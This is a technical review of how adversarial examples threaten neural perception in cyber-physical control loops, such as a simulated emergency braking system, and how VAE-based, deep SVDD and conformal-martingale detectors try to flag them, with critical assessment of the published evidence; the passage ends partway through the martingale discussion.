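# Detecting adversarial inputs to learned components of control systems with generative models

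## Learned components in control loops and the attacks on them

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process, such as a moving car or a water treatment plant, that computers sense and control. Many of these systems now contain learning-enabled components (LECs), which are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong, and an input that someone has deliberately altered to do this is an adversarial example. One family of defences trains a generative model on normal inputs. The model represents the distribution of those inputs, so it can reconstruct, score or sample them, and the defence raises an alarm when a new input fits the model poorly. How useful the alarm is depends on the control loop around it and on what the attacker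 knows.

### The loop and a braking testbed

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes the basic control loop. A sensor, such as a camera, measures the surroundings. A perception component uses the measurement to estimate quantities the controller needs, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller combines these estimates with other readings, such as the vehicle's own speed, and picks an action. The action changes the plant (the physical system being controlled), and the sensor then measures the new situation. Learned components can do the perception, the control or both. In an end-to-end design, a single network maps the camera image directly to steering, throttle and brake.

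Errors in this loop affect later inputs. A wrong distance estimate changes the braking, which changes the car's speed and position, and so every later image. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress in their survey of attacks and defences, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, that perception outputs feed planning and control with little or no human oversight, so a fault in one layer usually spreads to others.

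The standard example in this literature is an emergency braking system that Cai and Koutsoukos, at Vanderbilt University, built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car from about 100 m away. Twenty times a second, a network estimates the remaining distance from a camera image, and a second network uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force. The second network learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) over 1,000 simulated approaches, with a reward that favoured stopping 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle. The distance network learned from 8,160 images and had an average error of 0.56 m on test images.

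*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a second version of the testbed, which merges the distance network with the generative model used for detection. In one normal run the car started 98.03 m away at 96.95 km/h and stopped after 140 frames, or 7 seconds, with 1.83 m to spare, a fairly steady deceleration of about 3.8 m/s². At its starting speed the car travels 1.35 m per frame, so the whole stopping window is about two frames wide.

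### Adversarial examples when the output is a distance

Most work on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, where an attack either changes the label or does not. A distance estimator outputs a number that always has some error, so the size and direction of the error matter. For a network $f$ and an image $x$ that shows an obstacle at distance $y$, an adversarial example is an image $\tilde{x}$ close to $x$ for which $f(\tilde{x})$ is far from $y$.

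The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the original input, as measured by some norm. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common norms: $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

An attacker on the braking system wants the network to report a large distance when the obstacle is near. Cai and colleagues write this as a squared error toward a target output, which the attacker tries to make small:

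$$J(\tilde{x}, y^{\text{target}}) = |f(\tilde{x}) - y^{\text{target}}|^2$$

They set the target to 100 m and take one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a way to raise a classifier's error: compute how the error responds to each pixel, then move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. To approach a target, the attacker moves the other way:

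$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y^{\text{target}})\right)$$

The gradient here equals $2\,(f(x) - y^{\text{target}})\,\nabla_x f(x)$. While the estimate is below the 100 m target, the first factor is negative, the signs cancel, and the attack becomes $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f(x))$, which shifts each pixel in the direction that increases the estimated distance to the obstacle. A one-step attack therefore produces the same altered image for any target above the current estimate. Cai and colleagues use a step of 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness levels on the common pixel scale of 0 to 1.

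Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why small input changes can have a large effect. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by ε in the right direction moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.02, coordinated changes move the output by 2, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.02. For deep networks this explanation is a hypothesis, though the success of such a crude method supports it.

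Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fix the set of changes the attacker may make, then alternate between a small gradient step of size α and a projection Π back into that set. Aimed at a target distance, the update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{k}, y^{\text{target}})\right)\right)$$

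Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The target's value now matters, because the steps reverse once the estimate overshoots it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from small image classifiers, but PGD has become the usual minimum for a serious test.

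Random noise, single-step attacks and multi-step attacks also differ greatly in their effect on driving software. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead in OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They used recorded video and altered only the pixels showing that car. When the car was within 20 m, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 m on average, the single-step FGSM by 18.34 m, and Auto-PGD, a multi-step attack that adapts its own step size, by 34.45 m. Between 20 and 40 m, the shifts were 0.01, 4.25 and 8.43 m. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger shifts at close range to the car filling more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to alter. The attacks are therefore strongest at short range, where a braking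 system has the least room for error.

An attacker may want a car to brake needlessly or to brake too late. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of both attacks in the CARLA simulator, on cars that share their perception data. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs control the car and so change the component's later inputs. Making a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. Making a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the way delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases.

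### Changing the pixels or changing the scene

The formulas above assume a digital attack, in which the attacker can set pixel values frame by frame after the camera has captured the image. This requires access to the car's computer or its data links. Cai and colleagues concede that their attack may not be physically realizable and defend it as a way to probe the network's robustness. That defense is reasonable, but it leaves open how well a detector would work against a physical attack from the roadside.

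A physical attacker alters the scene that the camera records, for example with a sticker on a sign, a printed patch on a vehicle or paint on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos tested black lines on the road surface that led a simulated end-to-end controller off its path. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues explain that physical attacks are harder than editing pixels because the pattern has to work across distances, camera angles and lighting, and the attacker cannot touch the background. However, a patch can be conspicuous, provided that people take it for graffiti or decoration. The natural limit on a patch is its area, which is closer to an $L_0$ limit than to the $L_\infty$ limit of FGSM.

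Physical attacks on commercial products have had mixed success. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed speed-limit signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested existing attacks against several commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. This is probably in part because commercial systems commonly store the locations of signs they have detected, so fooling a few frames is not enough. Newer attacks are designed to last longer. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle driving ahead of the victim displayed patches that it updated as the two cars moved, diverting the simulated victim to a destination the attacker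 chose on 34 of 39 routes.

### What an alarm has to deliver

A detector in such a loop receives the same images as the perception network and decides for each frame whether to raise an alarm. Three quantities measure its performance. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to detect. The delay is the time or number of frames from the start of an attack to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but tends to increase the miss rate and the delay.

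Results on single images obscure the need for a low false-alarm rate more than any other requirement. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal frames, which would look respectable in a table of image-classification results. At 20 frames a second, an hour of driving contains 72,000 frames, so the driver gets 720 false alarms an hour, an average of one every five seconds. A single 7-second braking run has 140 frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run would be $1 - 0.99^{140}$, or about 76%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real false alarms would come in clumps, but the hourly total of wrongly flagged frames would stay the same. Reducing that total to one requires a per-frame rate of about 0.0014%. Cai and Koutsoukos note that a test on one frame at a time is oversensitive and that its false alarms interfere with the system's operation.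 They pool evidence before raising an alarm, which delays the alarm.

Suppose an attack suppresses all braking from the start of the normal run above. After roughly 2.3 seconds, or 45 frames, 37 m remain and stopping takes a deceleration of 9.8 m/s², about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. Both the alarm and the response have to happen within that time. An attack that begins with 10 m remaining, when the car in that run has slowed to about 28 km/h, leaves about 0.9 seconds. An average delay over many runs can therefore seem acceptable but be too long for attacks that begin late. *RACF* (2026), a resilience framework for autonomous cars, counts late braking as failure in its physical patch trials and also reports braking latency, which is a better measure than detection alone.

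Computation uses part of the same allowance. The braking system has 50 milliseconds per frame. The Vanderbilt detector reproduces each frame several times with its generative model, and Cai and colleagues measured a median of 38 milliseconds for ten reproductions and 77 for twenty. They describe their run times as much smaller than the sampling period, but twenty reproductions take longer than the period. A follow-up by Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, cut these times to 21 and 43 milliseconds. Heavier generative models take much longer. Chen and colleagues tried repairing attacked images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, and each image took one to two seconds. At motorway speed the car covers 27 to 54 m in that time.

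When the detector raises an alarm, Cai and Koutsoukos suggest switching to a different controller or handing over to a human. Braking hard in response to a false alarm can cause a crash. In simulations for *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a car that made an emergency stop for a phantom obstacle was hit from behind. If the fallback is an emergency stop, an attacker can also cause one by setting off the detector, without fooling the distance network. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name four requirements for defences in autonomous systems: real-time response, adaptability to new attacks, interpretability and resource efficiency. They do not list a low false-alarm rate, which is arguably the most important requirement for a detector in a control loop.

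### How much the attacker knows

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, distinguishes an attacker's knowledge of the network under attack from their knowledge of the detector. A white-box attacker has detailed information about the network, a grey-box attacker has some, such as the training data, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The basic forms of FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the network's gradients.

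Carlini and Wagner define three attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the network. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and find inputs that defeat it. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between models, so these inputs often defeat the real detector too. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and can search for an input that fools the network and evades the detector. Attacks that take the detector into account are called adaptive attacks.

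A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker will also fail against the other two, so that test comes first, but passing it is weak evidence of security. Cai and colleagues ran only that test on the braking system. Their FGSM attack uses the gradients of the distance network and does not account for the detector. Assuming an attacker who knows the distance network but not the detector is a little artificial in their design, because the distance network and the generative model share the convolutional layers that extract features from the image, so anyone who can compute the gradients already has part of the detector.

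## Scoring an input by how well a variational autoencoder reconstructs it

The generative model in the Vanderbilt detector is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that many researchers use autoencoder reconstructions to monitor autonomous systems at run time. They hope that a network trained to reconstruct normal images will reconstruct abnormal ones badly.

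### From image to code and back

An ordinary autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and the decoder expands the code into a reproduction $\hat{x}$. In a VAE the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes instead of a single code, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent variable $j$. The model draws a code from this distribution, and the decoder $g$ turns it into $\hat{x} = g(z)$, so two draws for the same image give slightly different reproductions. The first VAE that Cai and Koutsoukos built for the braking system has 1,024 latent variables and a decoder that mirrors the encoder's layers.

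Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Training maximises the evidence lower bound or, equivalently, minimises its negative as a loss. The first term of the bound, the expected value of $\log p(x|z)$, is higher when the decoder reproduces the input more accurately. If $p(x|z)$ is a Gaussian with unit variance centred on the decoder's output $g(z)$, then $\log p(x|z)$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - g(z)\|^2$ plus a constant, so maximising it means minimising squared error.

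The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Here it penalises codes that stray from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every latent variable. For that prior it works out as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

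This penalty keeps training from shrinking every $\sigma_j$ towards zero and scattering the codes, which would leave gaps that decode to meaningless images. It also makes neighbouring codes decode to similar images, so the model can generate new ones. The sum of the two terms never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, so training raises a lower bound on that log-probability.

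### Small errors on familiar images, no promise about others

The simplest score is the squared reconstruction error,

$$s(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

The reconstruction error should be small for images like those in the training set, because training minimised it on them. Neither the reconstruction term nor the KL term of the loss is computed on abnormal inputs during training, so a large error on such inputs is a hoped-for side effect that the loss does not enforce.

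That side effect can fail badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder with $d$ latent variables perfectly reconstructs every point on a flat $d$-dimensional surface through the data. This surface extends infinitely beyond the training data, so some points arbitrarily far from the data have zero reconstruction error. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can behave in much the same way, because beyond the edge of the data no further units switch on or off and the network is linear there.

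Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with only two latent variables on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. By decoding points from across the latent space, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every normal digit. The problem appeared in only some runs, depending on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. Some of the regions that produced such images vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. An engineer who has only normal data cannot easily tell whether their network has this problem, although searching for such images, as Bouman and Heskes recommend, would help.

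Their networks were plain autoencoders. A VAE's KL term discourages some of this by keeping the codes of training images near the prior, but it also acts only on those images. Bouman and Heskes cite earlier work by Nalisnick and colleagues in which VAEs failed to detect some out-of-distribution inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

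The opposite mistake, a large error on a harmless image, comes from the decoder's limited ability to reproduce images. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes blurry output as a major drawback of VAEs, even when the training images are sharp. Squared error encourages blur because, when several sharp images are compatible with one code, their average has the lowest expected error. In one normal run of the braking system, Cai and Koutsoukos saw the score rise as the car approached a speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct accurately, then fall once the car had passed it.

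Adversarial examples are also hard to detect this way because they are so close to normal images. Suppose an attack changes every pixel by at most ε = 0.02, on a scale of 0 to 1, and the VAE's reproduction stays the same. Then the root-mean-square error per pixel can rise by at most 0.02, and ordinary blur may well cause errors of that size. For the score to rise much further, the attack has to change the reproduction. An attack on the distance network is not designed to change the reproduction of a separate VAE, which is the best argument for connecting the VAE to the distance network.

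### Letting the predicted distance shape the code

The model that connects them comes from brain imaging. Zhao, Adeli and colleagues (2019), in *Variational AutoEncoder For Regression*, wanted to predict a person's age from a magnetic resonance scan, and to see what ageing looks like, using scans of 245 healthy people aged 18 to 86. They added two parts to the VAE. A regressor $q(c|x)$ predicts the target $c$ (age in their case, distance in the braking system) along with its uncertainty. A latent generator $p(z|c)$ replaces the single prior, so that each value of the target has its own expected region of latent space. In the original model the centre of that region moves along a straight line as the target changes:

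$$p(z|c) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, u c,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|u\| = 1$$

Only the direction $u$ carries the target. The other directions remain free to encode everything else in the image.

Training now maximises three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q(c|x)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|c)\right)\right]$$

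- The first term concerns the prediction. As written, it keeps the predicted distribution of $c$ close to a prior $p(c)$. When the true value is known for every training image, Zhao and colleagues replace it with $\log q(c|x)$ at that value, which rewards accurate predictions.
- The second term is the reconstruction term of the ordinary VAE.
- The third term ties the other two parts together. It penalises an image's code for lying away from the region that belongs to the predicted target.

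In the 2020 braking study, Cai and colleagues used this model as their merged network, replacing the straight line in the latent generator with two layers of a small neural network. The regressor's average error on test images was 0.40 m, compared with 0.56 m for the earlier stand-alone distance network, so merging did not reduce accuracy, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

The third term is claimed to help detect attacks. Suppose an image shows a stopped car 10 m ahead, and an attack changes the estimated distance to 30 m. During training, the third term placed the codes of 10 m and 30 m images in separate regions, and the decoder learned to draw a large car from the first region and a small one from the second. The attacked image still shows a large car, but its code lies in the 30 m region, so the decoder draws a car with a third of the width and a ninth of the area.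 The squared error is then large wherever the real car fills pixels that the drawn one does not.

For illustration, if the misdrawn pixels make up 10% of the image and are off by 0.3 each, they add 0.009 to the mean squared error, while the perturbation alone, at 0.02 per pixel, has a mean square of 0.0004. The effect should be strongest at close range, because between 80 m and 100 m the drawn car changes little in size and covers few pixels at both distances.

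The weak step is the claim that the code changes with the prediction. At run time the encoder computes the code from the image alone, through $q(z|x)$. The prediction influences the code only through what the encoder learned in training, where the image and the prediction nearly always agreed. If an attack fools the regressor but leaves the code in the 10 m region, the decoder reconstructs a nearby car, the reconstruction error stays small, and the detector misses the attack.

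The regressor and the encoder share convolutional layers, so an attack on the regressor also distorts features that the encoder uses. This makes it plausible that the attack does move the latent code. Cai and colleagues offer two pieces of direct evidence. In a two-dimensional map of the latent codes from one attacked run, the attacked images lie in regions that belong to other distances. They also show one pair of reconstructions, from before and after an attack. Both fit the explanation, but neither shows how an ordinary VAE would have scored the same images, and the 2020 study leaves that comparison to future work.

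### Does using the prediction help?

A test that isolated the benefit would use one fixed distance network and score one set of attacked images with two VAEs that differ only in their prior, $p(z|c)$ in one and $p(z)$ in the other. Both VAEs would need the same layers, training images, number of latent variables and false-alarm rate. Recording where each attacked image is encoded in the latent space would also test the explanation for the benefit.

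In their 2021 follow-up, Cai and colleagues conclude that their results show no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. But their results table has no row for an input-only VAE; every row uses the regression model, with or without a weighting of the pixels. They may have been comparing against the original input-only study, whose detector had already caught every run with heavy simulated rain. The regression model also caught every such run in 2021, so that test left no room for improvement. Their negative conclusion is therefore nearly as weakly supported as the earlier positive one, and it concerns natural changes in the images rather than attacks.

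The journal article *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) directly compares an ordinary VAE with a class-conditioned one, but on handwritten digits. Cai and colleagues extended the model to classification by letting $c$ be a predicted class, trained on six digits, and treated the other four as abnormal. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one reconstruction per image, the ordinary VAE reached 0.704 and the class-conditioned one 0.852. With several reconstructions, they reached 0.723 and 0.878. Both models scored 1.000 for digits on coloured backgrounds and for photographs of house numbers.

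This is evidence that the prediction can help, but its relevance to braking is limited. A digit from an unseen class has no correct label, so the classifier is bound to be wrong, and a prior with six separate clusters pushes the model toward reconstructing the image as one of those six classes. Distances vary continuously, with no such gaps. The article reports no input-only comparison for the braking system or for adversarial examples.

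The 2022 design also weakens the original explanation. Cai and colleagues train the regressor first and freeze it, then train the encoder, decoder and latent generator on the last two terms of the loss. The regressor appears to be a separate network with nearly the same layers as the encoder. If so, an attack computed from the regressor's gradients would shift the latent code only to the extent that it transferred to the encoder.

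A comparison under attack has to come from image classification. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed reconstructing an image from only the features of its predicted class. An adversarial image does not look like a typical member of that class, so the reconstruction error should be large. The successor paper adds another reason to use the prediction, which is that adversarial examples may lie within the distribution of normal images, where no estimate of that distribution will reveal them.

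In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) compared two convolutional classifiers with the same number of parameters. Each classifier had a small network that reconstructed the image from its last hidden layer. One reconstruction network received only the predicted class's group of features, while the other received all the features. At each detection threshold, 5% of normal validation images triggered a false alarm. The table gives the share of targeted PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches over many steps for a change to the image that is small in the $L_2$ norm.

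| Images | Attack | Predicted class only | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | PGD | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Carlini–Wagner | 8% | 47% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | PGD | 28% | 19% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Carlini–Wagner | 37% | 81% |
| House numbers in colour (SVHN) | PGD | 90% | 86% |
| House numbers in colour (SVHN) | Carlini–Wagner | 93% | 94% |

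Conditioning on the class greatly improved detection of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the two simpler image sets. It made detection of PGD somewhat worse on clothing images and hardly mattered on colour photographs, where both versions missed most attacks. Even the "all features" version is not an input-only detector, because the last hidden layer already contains most of what the prediction depends on, so this is not quite the comparison needed for the braking system.

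Qin and colleagues expect trouble with more complicated images because pixel distance measures visual similarity less well there, and because an encoding of one object's class cannot be expected to reproduce a whole scene with a background. The VAE for regression partly avoids the second problem, since most of its latent directions can describe the rest of the road. But a camera image from a car is much more like the house numbers than the digits. No one has tested whether the predicted distance improves the detection of attacks on the braking system.

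### Counting only the pixels that matter

The speed-limit sign shows what is wrong with treating all pixels alike: the sign had little to do with the distance to the car ahead, but it raised the score. In the 2021 study, Cai and colleagues therefore weight each pixel's error by its influence on the prediction. They measure that influence with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which runs backwards through the network from the output and divides the prediction among the units of each layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. For an image with height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ colour channels, and a relevance $r_{h,w}$ for each pixel position, the score becomes

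$$s_{\mathrm{LRP}}(x) = \frac{1}{HWC}\sum_{h,w,c'} r_{h,w}\left(x_{h,w,c'} - \hat{x}_{h,w,c'}\right)^2$$

where $c'$ runs over the colour channels. The 2022 article normalises the relevance so that images with different totals are comparable, and uses $\|r \cdot (x - \hat{x})\|^2$, which squares the weights too.

Suppose a sign covers 1% of an image and the decoder leaves it out, with a squared error of 0.25 there and 0.001 everywhere else. The unweighted average is about 0.0035, three and a half times its usual value. If the sign's relevance is zero, the weighted score hardly changes. But when the decoder cannot reproduce a detail on the car ahead, such as a number plate or the edge of a bumper, the weighting increases that error's effect on the score.

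The weighting also caused new false alarms. In the 2021 tests, three or four of 50 normal runs set off the weighted detector and none set off the unweighted one, although the weighted detector missed fewer of the runs with distances absent from the training data. Cai and colleagues explain that the car ahead fills more of the image towards the end of a run, so more pixels become relevant and the score rises. That is a bad time for a false alarm in a braking system. The 2022 article reports the same false-alarm counts, so the normalisation did not visibly reduce them. LRP adds about 5.5 milliseconds per frame.

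Neither study tested relevance weighting on adversarial examples, where it has a weakness because the relevance map comes from the network that the attacker is fooling. If the false estimate depends on pixels away from the car, the weights shift to those pixels, and errors in reconstructing the car count for less.

Another remedy is a better decoder. The 2022 article tests the σ-VAE, which balances the reconstruction and KL terms automatically and produces better samples. On unseen digits, the σ-VAE raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.879 with one reconstruction per image, but only from 0.878 to 0.879 with several.

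### Measuring distance in latent space

A detector can also avoid the decoder's drawing problems by not using the drawing. In the classification model, training gathers the codes of each class into a cluster, and Cai and colleagues score an input by its distance from the centre of the predicted class:

$$s_{\mathrm{dist}}(x) = \|z - \bar{z}_{c}\|^2$$

Here $\bar{z}_{c}$ is the mean code of the training examples with class $c$. This score beat reconstruction error on vibration data from a gearbox with five types of fault. The classifier was trained on recordings under a light load, and its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 60.5% under a heavy one. The AUROC for distinguishing the two loads was 0.573 with reconstruction error and 0.690 with distance from the class centre, which is still poor. On unseen digits the two scores were about equal. The σ-VAE, which helped reconstruction, reduced the distance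 score's AUROC on those digits from 0.874 to 0.803, because it separates the classes less cleanly in latent space.

Reconstruction error and distance from the predicted class's centre should miss different attacks, which is a reason to use both. If an attack moves an image's code into the middle of the wrong class, the decoder redraws the wrong object, so the reconstruction error is large but the distance is small. If an attack changes the prediction without moving the code, the reconstruction is good but the distance is large. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines distances from class prototypes with a reconstruction error based on perceptual similarity instead of raw pixels, and reports reliable detection on railway data. It mentions adversarial training only as a possible next step. Bouman and Heskes caution that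 abnormal inputs can have codes close to those of normal ones, in which case any score based on latent distance will miss them.

Cai and colleagues rule out the distance score for regression because a continuous target has no classes and so no class centres. Their braking experiments use only the reconstruction scores. But the latent generator provides a centre for every predicted distance, and the gap between that centre and the image's code would be a natural measure of disagreement between the regressor and the encoder. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, Ramakrishna, RahimiNasab and colleagues (2021) use a method that needs no classes. They train a VAE in which particular latent variables respond to particular image features, and score those variables, so an alarm also indicates which feature probably caused it.

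### Deep SVDD, a rival without a decoder

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, object to the whole approach of borrowing a model built for another task. Generative models learn to generate or compress, and detection is an afterthought. Their alternative, deep support vector data description (deep SVDD), trains a network $\phi$ with weights $\mathcal{W}$ to map normal inputs as close as possible to a fixed point $o$:

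$$\min_{\mathcal{W}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;\mathcal{W}) - o\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|\mathcal{W}^{\ell}\|_F^2$$

The sum runs over $n$ training images. The second term penalizes large weights in each layer $\ell$, and λ sets its strength. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $\|\phi(x) - o\|^2$. Ruff and colleagues tested the method on standard image sets and on adversarial stop signs.

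The objective has a trivial solution in which a network with bias terms (constants that each layer adds to its output) ignores the image and always outputs the centre $o$. The distance is then zero for every input, so the detector is useless. To prevent this collapse, the network must have no bias terms or bounded activation functions, and the centre must be computed from the network's outputs before this stage of training begins. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) later worked on ways around the problem in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*. Deep SVDD's objective suits detection better than the VAE's, but even without a collapse, its loss includes only normal inputs, so it also doesn't guarantee that abnormal inputs will score worse than normal ones.

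For the braking system, Cai and Koutsoukos first trained an ordinary autoencoder and copied its encoder's weights into the deep SVDD network, so training still involved some reconstruction. The resulting detector does not have to reproduce fine detail, and it takes about 2.2 milliseconds per frame, compared with 37 for a VAE that makes ten reconstructions. It reacted less to the speed-limit sign, but Cai and Koutsoukos attribute that to averaging over recent frames, not to the score. It does not use the predicted distance, and it gives engineers no reconstruction to inspect after an alarm. It also produces only one score per frame, whereas a VAE can sample many codes for the same image and score each reconstruction. A detector built on deep SVDD therefore has to combine scores from successive frames, which are not independent because they resemble one another.

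## Turning scores into an alarm

A reconstruction error is informative only when compared with the errors on normal images. Cai and Koutsoukos compare them using inductive conformal anomaly detection, a statistical procedure that ranks each new score among the scores of held-out normal images. They pool several rankings before raising an alarm. With the VAE, those rankings come from several reconstructions of the same frame. The resulting scores are not independent evidence, although Cai and Koutsoukos expected them to be.

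### From a score to a p-value

The engineer trains the VAE on most of the normal images and holds back the rest as a calibration set. Training images cannot be used for calibration because the VAE reconstructs them unusually well, so any new image would look abnormal by comparison. For the braking system, Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 calibration images in addition to the training images. The trained VAE reconstructs each calibration image once, and the detector stores the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The word "inductive" refers to this one-time split. The original conformal method recomputed every score for each new example, which would be far too slow for a camera.

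The conformal p-value of a new image $x$ is the share of calibration scores at least as large as its own:

$$p = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}|}{n}$$

If 51 of the 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.025.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If a new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, and no two scores tie, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. A detector that raises an alarm whenever $p$ is below 0.01 therefore flags about 1% of normal images, regardless of how good the VAE is.

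Exchangeability bounds the false-alarm rate for any score, but it puts no limit on missed attacks. If an engineer replaced the reconstruction error with a random number, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%, and the detector would catch only 1% of attacks. *CURA* (2026) applies conformal alarms to AI agents that operate a computer. At three settings, its false-alarm rate on held-out successful runs averaged 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%, while it caught only 24%, 41% and 56% of the failures.

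The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this average may not satisfy an engineer who has only one set. With 2,040 independent calibration images, the true rate behind a nominal 1% varies by only about 0.2 percentage points from one set to another. But images from the same drive are not independent, so the real variation is probably larger.

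### Betting against normality

A 1% false-alarm rate per frame is far too high at 20 frames a second, so the detector needs more evidence before it raises an alarm. The VAE reconstructs each frame $N$ times, and the detector scores each reconstruction and computes a p-value for it, giving $p_1, \dots, p_N$.

A martingale combines them. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the stake by $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Small p-values make this factor large, and p-values near 1 shrink the stake slightly. The bet is fair, because for uniform p-values the factor averages exactly 1:

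$$\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$$

If the p-values are also independent, the expected stake stays at 1 however many bets the gambler makes, so a very large stake is evidence that the image is not normal. A κ near 0 bets heavily on tiny p-values, and κ = 1 does not bet at all. Nobody knows the best κ in advance, so the simple mixture martingale averages over all of them:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \kappa\, p_k^{\kappa-1}\, d\kappa$$

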